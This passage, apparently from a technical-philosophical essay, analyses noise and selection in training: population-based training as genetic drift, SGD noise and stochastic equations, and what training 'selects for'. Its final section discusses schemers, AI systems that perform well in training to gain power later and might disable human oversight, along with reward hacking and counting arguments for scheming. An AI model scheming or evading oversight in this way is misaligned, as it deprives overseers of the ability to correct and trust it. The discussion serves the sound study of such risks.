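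With 20 such agents and normal distributions, the top four appear about 50 points better than average but are really only about 14 points better. The share of the apparent advantage that is real equals the variance in true merit divided by the total variance, here $400/(400+1000)$, or 29 per cent. If each agent played 512 episodes, the top four would appear about 27 points better and would really be 26 points better.

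Selection still operates with ten episodes, because the better agents are more likely to reach the top group, but it is less accurate, as it is when birds catch dark moths on light trees. Brandon would count the departure from the expected result as drift. On Millstein's account, the ranking becomes indiscriminate sampling only if the differences between the agents don't affect it.

A copied agent inherits its source's parameters but not the luck that raised its source's score, so it will tend to score lower at the next evaluation. In the Atari family tree, some copies did much worse than the agents they came from, even late in training. Jaderberg and colleagues thought this might be due to the instability of reinforcement learning. Some of the drop could also come from choosing agents partly for their luck.

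An alternative method of copying offers some protection against chance. Each agent compares itself with another chosen at random, and copies it only if the other agent's average is higher and the difference passes a statistical test. If the test had a two-sided threshold of 5 per cent, an agent would still copy an equally good one in about one comparison in 40.

### A population of equals

To see the effect of drift alone, suppose that 20 networks are equally good and stay that way. Their ranking then depends only on evaluation noise. In each round, each of the bottom four copies a network chosen at random from the top four.

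After one round, there are $20 \times 19/2 = 190$ pairs of networks. Four of these pairs consist of a copy and the network it came from. The four copies also form six pairs with one another, and each of these has a one-in-four chance of sharing a source, which adds 1.5 pairs on average. The probability that two randomly chosen networks share a source is therefore

$$c = \frac{4 + 6 \times \tfrac14}{190} = \frac{5.5}{190} \approx \frac{1}{34.5}.$$

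Evaluation noise reshuffles the ranking every round, so if we follow two lines of descent backwards, they have this same chance of meeting in each earlier round. Population geneticists use an approximation called the coalescent to extend this to a whole population. It assumes that only two lines meet at a time. When $k$ lines remain, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that could meet, so the average wait for the next meeting is $2/(c\,k(k-1))$ rounds. Adding up the waits from 20 lines down to one gives

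$$T \approx \sum_{k=2}^{20}\frac{2}{c\,k(k-1)} = \frac{2}{c}\left(1-\frac{1}{20}\right) \approx 65.6 \text{ rounds}.$$

The assumption is wrong for the most recent round, in which four lines disappear at once. But the error is small, because the formula gives 0.86 rounds for those four meetings and the true figure is one. The wait for the last two lines to meet takes 34.5 rounds, more than half of the total.

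After roughly 65 rounds, the whole population will usually descend from one of the original networks, although none was better than the others. Each had a one-in-20 chance of being the ancestor. The timing varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 37 rounds.

Wright-Fisher sampling redraws the whole population each round, so 20 gene copies would all descend from a single copy after only about 38 rounds. Population-based training replaces a fifth of the networks each round, so 20 networks drift about as slowly as 35 gene copies would under Wright-Fisher sampling.

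### What a single ancestor tells us

The image-generation run had 45 networks and about 200 rounds of copying. If all the networks had been equally good and had copied at the same time, they would have taken about 149 rounds on average to share one ancestor, according to the formula. About four in five such runs would have reached a shared ancestor by the final round. So we would expect this family tree from drift alone, though strong selection could also have produced it.

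Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the number of original networks with living descendants can only fall, so the population should eventually have one ancestor. They take the long survival of several branches as a sign that PBT explored several promising solutions before it settled on a winner, but drift also produces long-lived branches. In the population of 20 equals, exactly two founding families remain for about 34 of the 65 rounds, on average.

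A family tree from a single PBT run shows only which founder won. Running PBT many times from the same initial networks, with new seeds for the evaluations and the choice of which networks to copy, would give better evidence of whether that founder was superior. If the founders were equally good, each should win about one run in 20. If one founder won half the runs, its initial weights or hyperparameters probably gave it a real advantage.

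Small advantages are also easily lost. Otwinowski and LaMont give an example from the Moran model, in which one individual at a time reproduces and another dies. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage in a large population goes extinct 99 per cent of the time. In a population of 20, its chance of taking over is about 5.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral variant. PBT's ranking works differently from the Moran model, but it too selects only weakly for advantages that are small compared with the evaluation noise.

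Even when a lineage wins because it is better, some of its settings may not be useful. PBT copies the parameters and all the hyperparameters together, so an unhelpful setting can spread because it came with good parameters. Similarly, thick skin can spread among lizards because the thick-skinned ones happen to be fast.

### Luck that PBT can use

Some networks really are better because of luck. For example, an agent may stumble on a good strategy early and learn from it. What it learns is stored in its parameters, so PBT can copy it. Jaderberg and colleagues call this kind of luck "exploration luck". It differs from a lucky score, which disappears at the next evaluation.

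"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" tries to separate the benefit of copying parameters from that of tuning hyperparameters by running population-based training (PBT) with only one of the two, using 20 agents on four of the navigation and memory tasks. Averaged over the four tasks, full PBT scored 68 per cent of human performance and random search scored 58 per cent. Copying only the parameters gave 55 per cent, which was better than random search on two tasks and worse on the other two. Adjusting only the hyperparameters gave 43 per cent.

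In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 agents to control simulated bodies, all with the same fixed hyperparameters. The only evolutionary step was to clone the parameters of the best agents. They scored each agent on 512 episodes, which reduced the effect of luck on the scores. On two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the population with cloning did better than 32 agents trained independently. Since the hyperparameters were all the same, the gain must have come from chance differences in what the agents had learned.

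On other tasks, the population with cloning fell behind the independent agents. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity caused by greed, meaning the repeated copying of whichever agents are currently ahead. But drift would also remove diversity. Their PBT runs replaced a quarter of the agents every million steps, and the longer comparisons lasted about a billion steps, or 1,000 rounds. By the coalescent approximation, 32 equally good agents would share one ancestor after about 84 rounds.

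Agents copied from a common ancestor grow apart because each copy trains with its own noise. How far they separate depends on when they were copied. The image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues copied after the first few per cent of training usually ended in the same region of the loss landscape, so late copying may leave a population with little real variety. Reinforcement learning could be different, because agents that behave differently also collect different data.

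### Winning early and losing later

The best-known failure of PBT comes more from selection than from chance. PBT copies the networks that currently perform best, and some settings bring quick gains but reduce later ones. Lowering the learning rate, the usual example, often improves performance immediately, partly because the parameters fluctuate less, but doing so too early slows the network's later progress.

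In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) measured this drawback on ImageNet. They ran PBT with 50 networks, then trained a new network from scratch using the learning rate schedule that had produced the best one. The new network classified 71.7 per cent of test images correctly, while a hand-tuned schedule gave 76.6 per cent. Replaying a schedule is also a good check on luck, since the new network inherits the schedule but not the parameters. The original PBT networks had scored 70.9 per cent, so the poor result came from the schedule rather than an unlucky run.

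Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into sub-populations with different standards of success. One sub-population selects for current accuracy, as ordinary PBT does. The others select networks that have good prospects:

- An additional worker, called an evaluator, copies a network's parameters and trains them with hyperparameters from the next, greedier sub-population.
- The program compares how fast different evaluators improve from the same level of performance. A network scores well if its evaluator improves quickly.
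- If an evaluator does better than the network whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that network takes over the evaluator's parameters.

A network with a high learning rate may look mediocre but improve quickly once the rate falls, and FIRE PBT can keep it long enough for this to happen. The method relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar performance and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. Networks retrained with the schedules it found using 50 workers reached 76.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as with the hand-tuned schedule.

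Doulazmi and colleagues think this assumption is quite strong and prefer to wait and see which agents do well. They split 32 agents into four groups, which copy their best members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 rounds respectively. Agents can move between groups, but when a slower group takes parameters from a faster one, it does not take the hyperparameters. This protects the slower group from settings that bring only quick gains.

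On Walker2D, ordinary PBT led random search by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005 and the four-group version 9,545. By then, PBT was behind random search on four of the five tasks.

Choosing new hyperparameters less randomly does not cure PBT's greediness and can make it worse. Some variants of PBT choose them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings will work well. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five variants and found that the Bayesian ones tended to be greedier. This helped when quick gains also led to better long-term results and did harm when they did not. They also found that the theory behind the Bayesian variants guarantees only that results approach those of the greediest schedule, although earlier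 work had claimed that they approach those of the best one.

The time between rounds matters more, but the best value depends on the task. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reports that existing variants did best on the control task Humanoid when each round took 10 or 33 per cent of the training budget, whereas rounds of 1 or 3 per cent worked better on Hopper, another control task. The paper's own method starts with rounds of 1 per cent and restarts with rounds twice as long whenever progress stalls. Averaged over eight tasks, it did better than five earlier variants with untuned round lengths. One earlier variant scored slightly higher when given the best round length for each task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

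This method also adds noise deliberately. At each restart, half the networks get new random parameters. The other half keep their old parameters, shrunk to a fifth of their size, with random values added. In tests on four tasks, performance was much worse when the restart kept the old parameters exactly or replaced them all with random ones. The added noise restores some of the differences between networks that copying removes. We can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit comes from this greater variety or from moving each network out of a poor region.

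### Evolution strategies and robustness

In evolution strategies, the population consists of variants of one central network. At each step, the program creates the variants by adding random numbers to the central network's parameters, and measures the loss of each. It then moves the central network towards the variants that did well and discards every variant. Whitelam explains that evolution strategies of this kind estimate the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average loss over the variants.

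If each parameter receives an independent random change with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the smoothed loss has the same form as Schmid and Murray's effective loss:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The method therefore favours parameters that tolerate such changes.

Suppose a network with one parameter has a sharp minimum with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a flat minimum with a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed losses are 0.005 and about 0.1, so the sharp minimum is better. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they are 0.5 and 0.105, so the flat minimum is better. The two smoothed losses are equal at about $\sigma = 0.045$.

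This resembles survival of the flattest. Whitelam's genetic algorithm lacks this preference for flat minima when the parent is at the bottom of the sharp minimum. It keeps the parent unless a mutant does at least as well, so if the mutations are small, it rejects every mutant, no matter how much worse each one does.

The preference for robustness depends on how far the variants spread, not on whether they are random. In the example, the program could test just two variants, at $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, and their average loss at each minimum would equal the smoothed loss. If the program draws variants at random, testing more of them makes the estimate less noisy without weakening the preference, whereas reducing $\sigma$ weakens it.

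Because the trace adds up the curvatures along all the parameters, the effect can be large in a big network even when each change is tiny. If a billion parameters had an average curvature of 0.001, changes with $\sigma = 0.001$ would raise the smoothed loss by 0.5. Whitelam cites work in which gradient-free methods of this general kind trained networks of about that size.

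## Is the noise in the training run or in our description of it?

Someone could accept every experimental result so far and still deny that noise caused any of them. The case for this applies the statisticalist view of drift to training:

1. In an ordinary run, the computer calculates only minibatch gradients.
2. Gradient noise is the difference between a minibatch gradient and an average that the computer never calculates.
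3. A difference from an average sums up what happened but does not make anything happen.
4. Therefore gradient noise does not cause anything in an ordinary run.

### An average that nobody calculates

The first premise is true for a practical reason. Mori and Ueda considered strengthening the noise with a formula that contains the gradient over the whole training set. That gradient would take too much computation to calculate at every step, so they used a second minibatch instead.

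However, a quantity can matter even if nothing calculates it. A seesaw's centre of mass determines which way it tips, for example. The average gradient is as definite as a centre of mass, because the parameters and the training data fix it.

The computer doesn't use the average gradient over the full training set to compute a minibatch step, though we use that average to describe the step as a mean term plus noise. Suppose four training examples have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and 1, and a minibatch contains only the first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is −0.3, which we describe as a mean term of −0.1 and noise of −0.2. If the third example's gradient were −5 instead, the step would still be −0.3, because the minibatch doesn't include that example. But the average would fall from 1 to 0, so we would describe the step as a mean term of 0 and noise of −0.3.

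The best support for the argument from description is that we changed the noise in a step without changing the step itself. Over a thousand steps, though, the new example would come up about 250 times, and the run would take a different path. The average gradient therefore helps predict the path of a run, even though no individual step uses it.

### Which average?

The second premise does not specify which average we mean. Full-batch training has noise if we average over the wider distribution of data, but not if we average over the training set. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, allow an average over any distribution, so the mathematics does not determine which one to use.

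If noise appears or disappears when we choose a different average, it may seem to exist only in our description. Otsuka discusses a similar argument about fitness by Denis Walsh, who claimed that a real causal relationship cannot reverse when we redescribe a population. Walsh pointed to a model in which one type seems fitter when we look at small groups and its rival when we look at the whole population. Otsuka replies that the size of an evolving population is an objective fact, which biologists have to estimate. Whether the population they choose to study fits their model's assumptions is not up to them.

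The same reply works for training. We can split a step into any average, even one over unrelated data, plus the difference from that average, and the algebra will be correct. But the differences average to zero over the possible draws only if we use the average for the distribution that the program draws from. When a program reshuffles a fixed training set, that is the training-set average.

The wider distribution matters when we ask what would have happened with different training data. A minibatch gradient differs from the average gradient over that distribution partly because the minibatch differs from the training set, and partly because the training set differs from the distribution. If single-example gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, the first difference has variance of about $\sigma^2/B$ and changes at every step. The second has variance $\sigma^2/N$ and, at given parameter values,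 stays the same for the whole run.

With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, the second variance is about 390 times smaller. But errors that change from step to step partly cancel, while a constant error adds up. If the gradients did not change along the way and the minibatches were independent, the typical displacements after $T$ steps would be

$$\eta\sigma\sqrt{T/B} \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\sigma\, T/\sqrt{N}.$$

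The two displacements are equal at $T = N/B$, which is one pass through the data. After 100 passes, the displacement due to the choice of training set would be ten times as large as the one due to the data order. A new seed for the data order changes only the latter, and changing the former requires a new training set. The choice of average therefore depends on which kind of sampling we are asking about.

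### From single departures to the way of sampling

The third premise is correct for a single step. The noise in a step is part of the step by definition, so it cannot cause the step.

The spread of the noise over many steps, unlike the noise in a single step, could be a cause. At given parameter values, it depends on the examples, the batch size and the way the program draws minibatches. Its supposed effects, such as test accuracy thousands of steps later, are logically separate from it. The same distinction applies to dice. The amount by which one throw exceeds 3.5 causes nothing, but if we swap an ordinary die for one with three 3s and three 4s, the average stays at 3.5 while the spread shrinks, and a gambler who bets on the throws will go broke less often.

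A defender of the argument can fairly answer that we changed the way of sampling and not the noise. But then both sides accept that the way of sampling affects the network, and they disagree only about whether "noise" refers to anything more than that.

### Does it matter that a seed determines the draws?

In a seeded run, no draw is strictly a matter of chance. This could trouble someone who follows Bourrat, since he thought it reasonable to speak of population-level causes in drift when truly indeterministic events are involved. But Millstein's definition does not require indeterminism. If the program shuffles the data before training starts, the later parameters cannot influence the order, so the draw is indiscriminate with respect to them.

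We can check a training setup against Otsuka's requirement that the relevant factors be causally unconnected. If one seed determines both the initial parameters and the data order, they have a common cause, and an experimenter who changes that seed cannot tell which of them made the difference. Using separate seeds solves this problem. The requirement fails more seriously when a training method chooses examples on which the network is currently doing badly, because the parameters then influence which examples are drawn.

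If noise means a difference from the average, it does not require uncertainty. If a program draws without replacement from four examples with gradients of 1, −1, 1 and 3, and has already drawn the first three, the last draw must be the example with a gradient of 3. Its gradient still differs from the average of 1 by 2.

### Changing the noise and nothing else

The table compares changing the batch size with other ways to alter the noise.

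| Change | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| A larger batch | The average gradient at a given point | Steps per pass, or the amount of data used, and the highest usable learning rate |
| Equal random noise in all directions, added to full-batch training | Learning rate, number of steps, average step | The directions of the noise differ from those of minibatch noise |
| Two minibatches with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ | Learning rate, batch size, average step, directions of the noise | The chances of very large and very small departures differ from those in a smaller batch |
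| Gaussian noise with the covariance of minibatch noise, added to full-batch training | Learning rate, number of steps, average step, strength and directions of the noise | The shape of the distribution |
| A different sampling order | Learning rate, batch size, and the possible minibatches at each step with their probabilities | How the draws at different steps are related |

If minibatch noise were Gaussian, the weighted pair in the third row would be equivalent to a smaller batch of size

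$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

With batches of 5,000 and $\alpha = 10$, that is about 28. Mori and Ueda found that the two are not equivalent in practice, so even noise with the right strength and directions may not be an exact substitute.

Li and colleagues used the method in the fourth row. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in three ways with the same learning rates. SGD with batches of 125 classified 89.4 per cent of test images correctly. Full-batch training reached 75.5 per cent. Full-batch training with added Gaussian noise, whose covariance matched that of the minibatch noise at each point, reached 89.3 per cent.

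In the third of these runs, the computer did calculate the average gradient, and the noise was a separate ingredient. A training procedure built from these two parts would get almost the same accuracy, which shows that splitting the step into a mean term and noise is more than a way of describing it. However, this does not make noise a separate ingredient of ordinary SGD.

The 14-point gap shows the effect of removing the noise at these learning rates, but it doesn't establish how well noiseless training can do. Part of the gap might have little to do with which minima noise favours. Li and colleagues' classifier had normalisation layers, which make a network's output largely insensitive to the overall size of the weights before them. The gradient is then perpendicular to the vector of those weights, so without weight decay every step makes the vector longer. Noise increases the mean squared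 length of a step, so the vector grows faster. A perpendicular step of length 1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 5.7 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 2.9. Noise could therefore cause part of the gap by acting like a gradual reduction in the learning rate.

### Idle or only replaceable?

Geiping and colleagues matched the accuracy of SGD after they took the noise out of the updates and added a fixed penalty to the loss, among other changes. This doesn't show that the noise has no effect in an ordinary run, because the changes may have replaced its effect. To show that, we would have to remove the noise, put nothing in its place and get the same result. Li and colleagues removed it and lost 14 points of accuracy.

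The penalty grows with the variance between groups of images, so differences between examples still affect training, even without a changing sequence of minibatches.

A fixed penalty also can't reproduce the differences that noise causes between runs, though it can reproduce a shift in the average result. If the initial parameters are fixed and nothing else is random, full-batch training with the penalty produces the same network each time, apart from small differences in the hardware's arithmetic. SGD with 100 different data orders produces 100 networks that disagree about some images.

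The replacement does support a narrower version of the argument from description. If a deterministic rule produces the same shift, the shift does not require chance, and "noise" may be a misleading name for its cause.

### When an equation with noise is a good model

The stochastic differential equation treats noise as a separate term, but the proof that it approximates SGD does not show that noise is a real part of training. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves the approximation in the "weak" sense, which means that averages over many runs, such as the average size of the weights, are close, though individual runs need not match.

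Ankirchner and Perko (2024) point out that the equation without noise is also a first-order approximation of SGD, with an error in its averages that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The stochastic equation in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) is more accurate, with an error proportional to the square of the learning rate. Both equations therefore work at very small learning rates, so the success of the stochastic one is poor evidence that noise matters. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) adds that a stochastic equation becomes the simplest adequate model if the noise grows as the learning rate shrinks.

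The standard proofs also cover only a fixed, finite stretch of training, so they do not by themselves justify claims about where SGD settles in the long run. Many theories of flat minima make such claims.

Practical learning rates are not tiny, so Li and colleagues devised a test for ordinary settings. Their method, SVAG, combines two minibatches much as Mori and Ueda did, but also shortens the steps:

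1. Choose a whole number $\ell$ and divide the learning rate by $\ell$.
2. At each step, give the two minibatch gradients weights of $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{2\ell-1})$ and $\tfrac12(1-\sqrt{2\ell-1})$.
3. Take $\ell$ times as many steps.

With $\ell = 5$, the weights are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to 5, so the noise variance is five times larger. Each step is a fifth of the usual size. If the gradients hardly change over five of these steps, the total movement has the same mean as one step of SGD, and also the same variance, since $5 \times (1/5)^2 \times 5 = 1$. As $\ell$ increases, the process provably approaches the stochastic equation. If accuracy stays the same as $\ell$ rises from 1, the equation is a good model of accuracy in that setting.

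When an image classifier was trained with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for SGD and SVAG stayed close together. When both numbers were eight times larger, the curves separated. The noise scale $\eta/B$ is the same in both settings, so the equation is also the same. Li and colleagues explain that when the approximation fails in this way, SGD performs worse while the equation still performs well. Someone who studied only the equation would therefore have expected the large-batch run to do well.

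The equation fails because, for motion over a short time, it drops part of the mean squared length of a step. The full value is $\eta^2(V + G)$, where $V$ is the total variance of the minibatch gradient and $G$ is the squared length of the average gradient. The equation keeps only the part from $V$, which is harmless while $V$ is much larger than $G$. For networks with normalisation layers that train until their statistics stop changing, Li and colleagues prove that once $G$ exceeds $V$, at least one of three long-run averages must differ between SGD and the equation by a factor of more than 1.4. These averages are the squared size of the weights, the squared average gradient and the noise variance.

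Large batches violate the condition because $V$ falls as the batch grows. The batch size at which $V$ equals $G$ is McCandlish and colleagues' gradient noise scale, so the equation should fail once the batch size exceeds that scale late in training.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* extends the test to Adam and similar optimisers, using the square-root rule to adjust the learning rate. The test is still needed when a scaling rule works. Li and colleagues give an example in which multiplying the learning rate and batch size by the same factor works at every batch size, although the equation is never a good approximation.

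### Rare, very large steps

The usual equation also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, which makes very large departures extremely rare. According to Li and colleagues, Umut Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning very large departures are far more common than a Gaussian distribution allows. In their models, the variance can be infinite. Zeke Xie and colleagues objected that the evidence rested on strong assumptions, and Li and colleagues proved that the measurement method could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* also concludes that the variance is finite.

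At any point in a run on a finite training set, the noise has finite variance, because there are only finitely many possible minibatches. But noise with finite variance can still be far from Gaussian. Mori and Ueda think minibatch noise usually is, because at some stages of training the network classifies some examples confidently and others badly. A few examples then have much larger gradients than the rest.

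The shape of the noise can matter even when its mean and variance do not change. A network might start at the lowest point of a valley that extends 0.5 to either side, with each step halving its distance from that point and then adding noise. If the noise is always +0.1 or −0.1, the network never gets more than 0.2 away, so it never leaves the valley. If the noise is zero in 99 steps out of 100 and +1 or −1 in the other, its variance is still 0.01, but the network leaves the first time the noise isn't zero, which takes 100 steps on average.

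In the experiment with matched Gaussian noise, however, the shape of the noise made almost no difference to test accuracy. This conflicts with Mori and Ueda's suggestion that non-Gaussian noise makes networks generalise worse. The conflict may be minor, because batches of 125 already average out some of the effect of unusual examples, and the gains from Mori and Ueda's method were small. At least for image classifiers at common batch sizes, the strength and directions of the noise seem to affect accuracy much more than its shape does.

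### Drawing with and without replacement

Sampling order provides a cleaner comparison. Adhikari and colleagues study two procedures, both of which use minibatches of distinct examples. Sampling with replacement draws each minibatch independently, while sampling without replacement uses every example once before reusing any. Before we know the earlier draws, every possible minibatch is equally likely at any given step in both procedures, so at the same parameter values, the noise in a single step has exactly the same distribution.

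Sampling with replacement and sampling without it produce very different amounts of noise over a whole pass. If the four example gradients stayed at 3, 1, −1 and 1 throughout, a pass without replacement at a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the parameter by exactly 0.4 in any order. Four draws with replacement would lower it by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.28.

In a real network, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the order of the examples has some effect. If each example's loss has a curvature of 1, the standard deviation after one pass is about 0.033 without replacement and 0.245 with it. Adhikari and colleagues derive the general result that the noise from pass to pass depends on curvature when sampling is without replacement. In their test on a network with seven parameters, the typical fluctuations at the end of each pass were about a hundred times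 smaller than with independent draws. The network also fluctuated around a point slightly away from the minimum of the loss. The networks were very small and the learning rates were low, and the comparison doesn't cover the larger fluctuations within a pass.

Adhikari and colleagues also found a difference between SGD and drift. In the Wright-Fisher model with constant mutation and selection, the population reaches an equilibrium in which any change is as common as its reverse. A network trained with SGD tends to keep circling the minimum in one direction, because SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others. This circling would not appear in a model with equal noise in all directions.

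In SGD, the parameters vary less along flatter directions, which is the opposite of what happens in an ordinary physical equilibrium. But Adhikari and colleagues describe another training procedure that shows the same pattern and does reach equilibrium, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone which kind of noise produced it.

Clatterbuck supported a causal reading of drift by showing that models with the same mean and variance can predict different results. Her argument applies well to the order of sampling, because an engineer can change the order directly, and this changes the results without changing the mean and variance of the noise at each step. It applies less well to the shape of the noise, which had little effect on accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment.

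A statisticalist can accept these findings as facts about training procedures and still deny that noise is anything more. But they can no longer treat the effects of noise as simple arithmetic on departures from an average, because the departures at each step have the same distribution in both procedures. To predict the difference in effects, we also need to know how the program draws its minibatches from one step to the next.

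## What is training said to select for, and what does noise leave undecided?

Many claims about training take the form "training selects for X", where X might be low loss, simplicity or a motive. These claims are easy to misread, because a feature that all successful networks share may have done nothing to make them successful. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober uses to illustrate the problem. The toy has four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. If we put balls of different sizes on the top platform and shake the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. These balls also happen to be green. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because colour makes no difference to whether a ball fits through a hole.

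### By-products and rival explanations

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) defines the difference in terms of causes. A population undergoes selection for a trait if and only if the trait causes organisms in it to reproduce more successfully. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If organisms with hearts replace organisms without them, both traits spread, but there was selection only for pumping blood.

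Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there can't be selection for just one of two traits that always occur together, since natural selection has no mind and no laws about selection could distinguish the traits. Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, which experiments can test. We could stop a heart's pumping or its thumping without stopping the other, and see which change harms the organism. When two genes always occur together, geneticists can disable one, then the other, then both.

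The same test works on a network. Suppose a classifier of farm animals has one neuron that responds to hooves and another that responds to grass, and the grass neuron's outgoing weights are all zero. Setting the hoof neuron's output to zero raises the loss, but doing the same to the grass neuron changes nothing, so the grass neuron is present in a low-loss network without helping to lower the loss. As with genes, it is also worth silencing neurons in pairs, because if either of two neurons can replace the other, silencing only one may not change the loss.

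SGD treats such by-products differently from how the toy treats colour. The gradient for a weight measures how the loss would change if that weight alone changed a little, so it separates what affects the loss from what merely accompanies it. While the grass neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero on every example, and no update improves its response to grass. If responding to grass would correct some remaining errors, the outgoing weights will start to grow, but then the neuron is no longer a by-product.

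Gradients can't distinguish between two strategies that produce the same behaviour on all the training data. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand edge. Heading for the coin and heading for the edge earned the same reward, so the training data favoured both strategies over standing still but didn't favour either over the other. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often went to the edge anyway.

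Sober also distinguishes two kinds of explanation, which Luque illustrates with a class in which every child reads at third-grade level. We could explain this by saying that the school admits only children who read at that level, or by describing how each child learned to read. Sober thinks explanations by natural selection are of the first kind, like the explanation of the toy, in which no ball changes size as it falls. An explanation of a single SGD run is of the second kind, because the run changes one network. The first kind applies when an engineer trains 20 networks and keeps the best, or uses PBT.

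Luque objects that natural selection is not always a filter. In his animated game, which starts with one blue ball and one red, each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. After five generations there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. But this kind of selection still requires copying, which a single run of SGD does not do. Saying that such a run "selects for" low loss is therefore best taken as shorthand for saying that it moves the network towards low loss because the loss is lower there.

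### From low loss to simplicity

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of the claim that training also favours something besides reward, such as simplicity. On the first reading, simplicity matters only because it helps a model earn reward. For example, a model with a simple goal might need fewer parameters to store it and could use the rest to perform better. On the second reading, simplicity is an extra criterion, so training tends to produce the simpler of two models even when both earn the same reward.

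Only the second reading covers cases where the loss is equal. Most claims about flat minima concern such cases and need a mechanism, such as noise-induced bias or the extra slope from finite steps.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a simple goal could help on the first reading. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses 1 per cent of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so that each concept takes a million parameters. A model whose goal took only one parameter would save at most a millionth of its capacity.

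The real saving is probably much smaller, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty whatever its goal is. Its goal only has to pick out one of the concepts it already has. If it has $2^{50}$ concepts, a label of 50 binary digits is enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per digit, a simpler goal would save about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of the total. Carlsmith doubts that real networks store goals so neatly, but the calculation makes it hard to believe that training favours simple goals because they free up parameters. Anyone who thinks training does favour them has to rely on the second reading, which requires evidence that training has such a bias and that it applies to goals.

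### From behaviour to motives

Carlsmith mainly asks whether training might produce what he calls schemers, AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He compares them with models that care about the task itself, those that care about something closely correlated with the task, and those that care about reward in the current episode. All four kinds could earn high reward.

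In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a general way of thinking about what training selects for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, explains it with a diagram of causes and effects. The diagram starts with a cognitive pattern, a part of a neural network's processing that influences the network's actions, and then traces the consequences of those actions. In one such chain, a network writes code that passes a test, this earns reward, training strengthens the pattern, and the pattern goes on to influence the network's behaviour after release. The behavioural selection model predicts that the patterns most likely to influence behaviour after release are those whose actions in training do most to bring about that influence.

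Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard, and they differ in which part of the chain they aim for:

- Fitness-seekers aim for influence after release, or for something that comes shortly before it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim for something later in the chain. They want long-term power to pursue some other goal, and influence after release is a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of aims that usually come earlier in the chain, such as passing the tests by any means or telling users what they want to hear.

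If only one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three kinds behave that way during training. In Sober's terms, training selects for that behaviour. It also selects for each of the three motives over motives that earn less reward, because each causes the rewarded actions. But it does not select for any of the three over the others.

The differences matter once circumstances change. If test cases are no longer available, a kludge that relies on exploiting them has little to guide its behavior, while a competent reward-seeker will look for new ways to earn reward. A schemer might try to disable human oversight. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* therefore warns against inferring a motive from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* adds that training could improve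 a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motives.

Some alignment researchers object that people wrongly infer "this pattern aims for reward" from "reward strengthened this pattern". In the training program, reward is a number that affects the size and direction of an update. It shapes the computations that led to it, but those computations need not represent reward, just as a small ball can fall through a hole without representing holes. The objection is sound, and it is consistent with the behavioural selection model, since a kludge may have no concept of reward. But it does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely. A model that aims for reward can adapt when the task changes, so we expect it to have an advantage over a kludge if new situations keep arising in training. Whether that advantage outweighs the disadvantage of having to reason about reward is an empirical question.

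The behavioural selection model also leaves out some influences. The follow-up concedes that reflection might be the main source of an AI system's motives, and notes that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment. Motives could therefore keep changing after training ends.

### Counting the possible goals

If rewarded behaviour doesn't determine the motive, it is tempting to count the motives that remain. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith's version goes as follows:

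1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins in the current episode.
2. Almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming, provided that performing well in training is a good way to gain power. A model might want paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that perform well than non-schemers that do.
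4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

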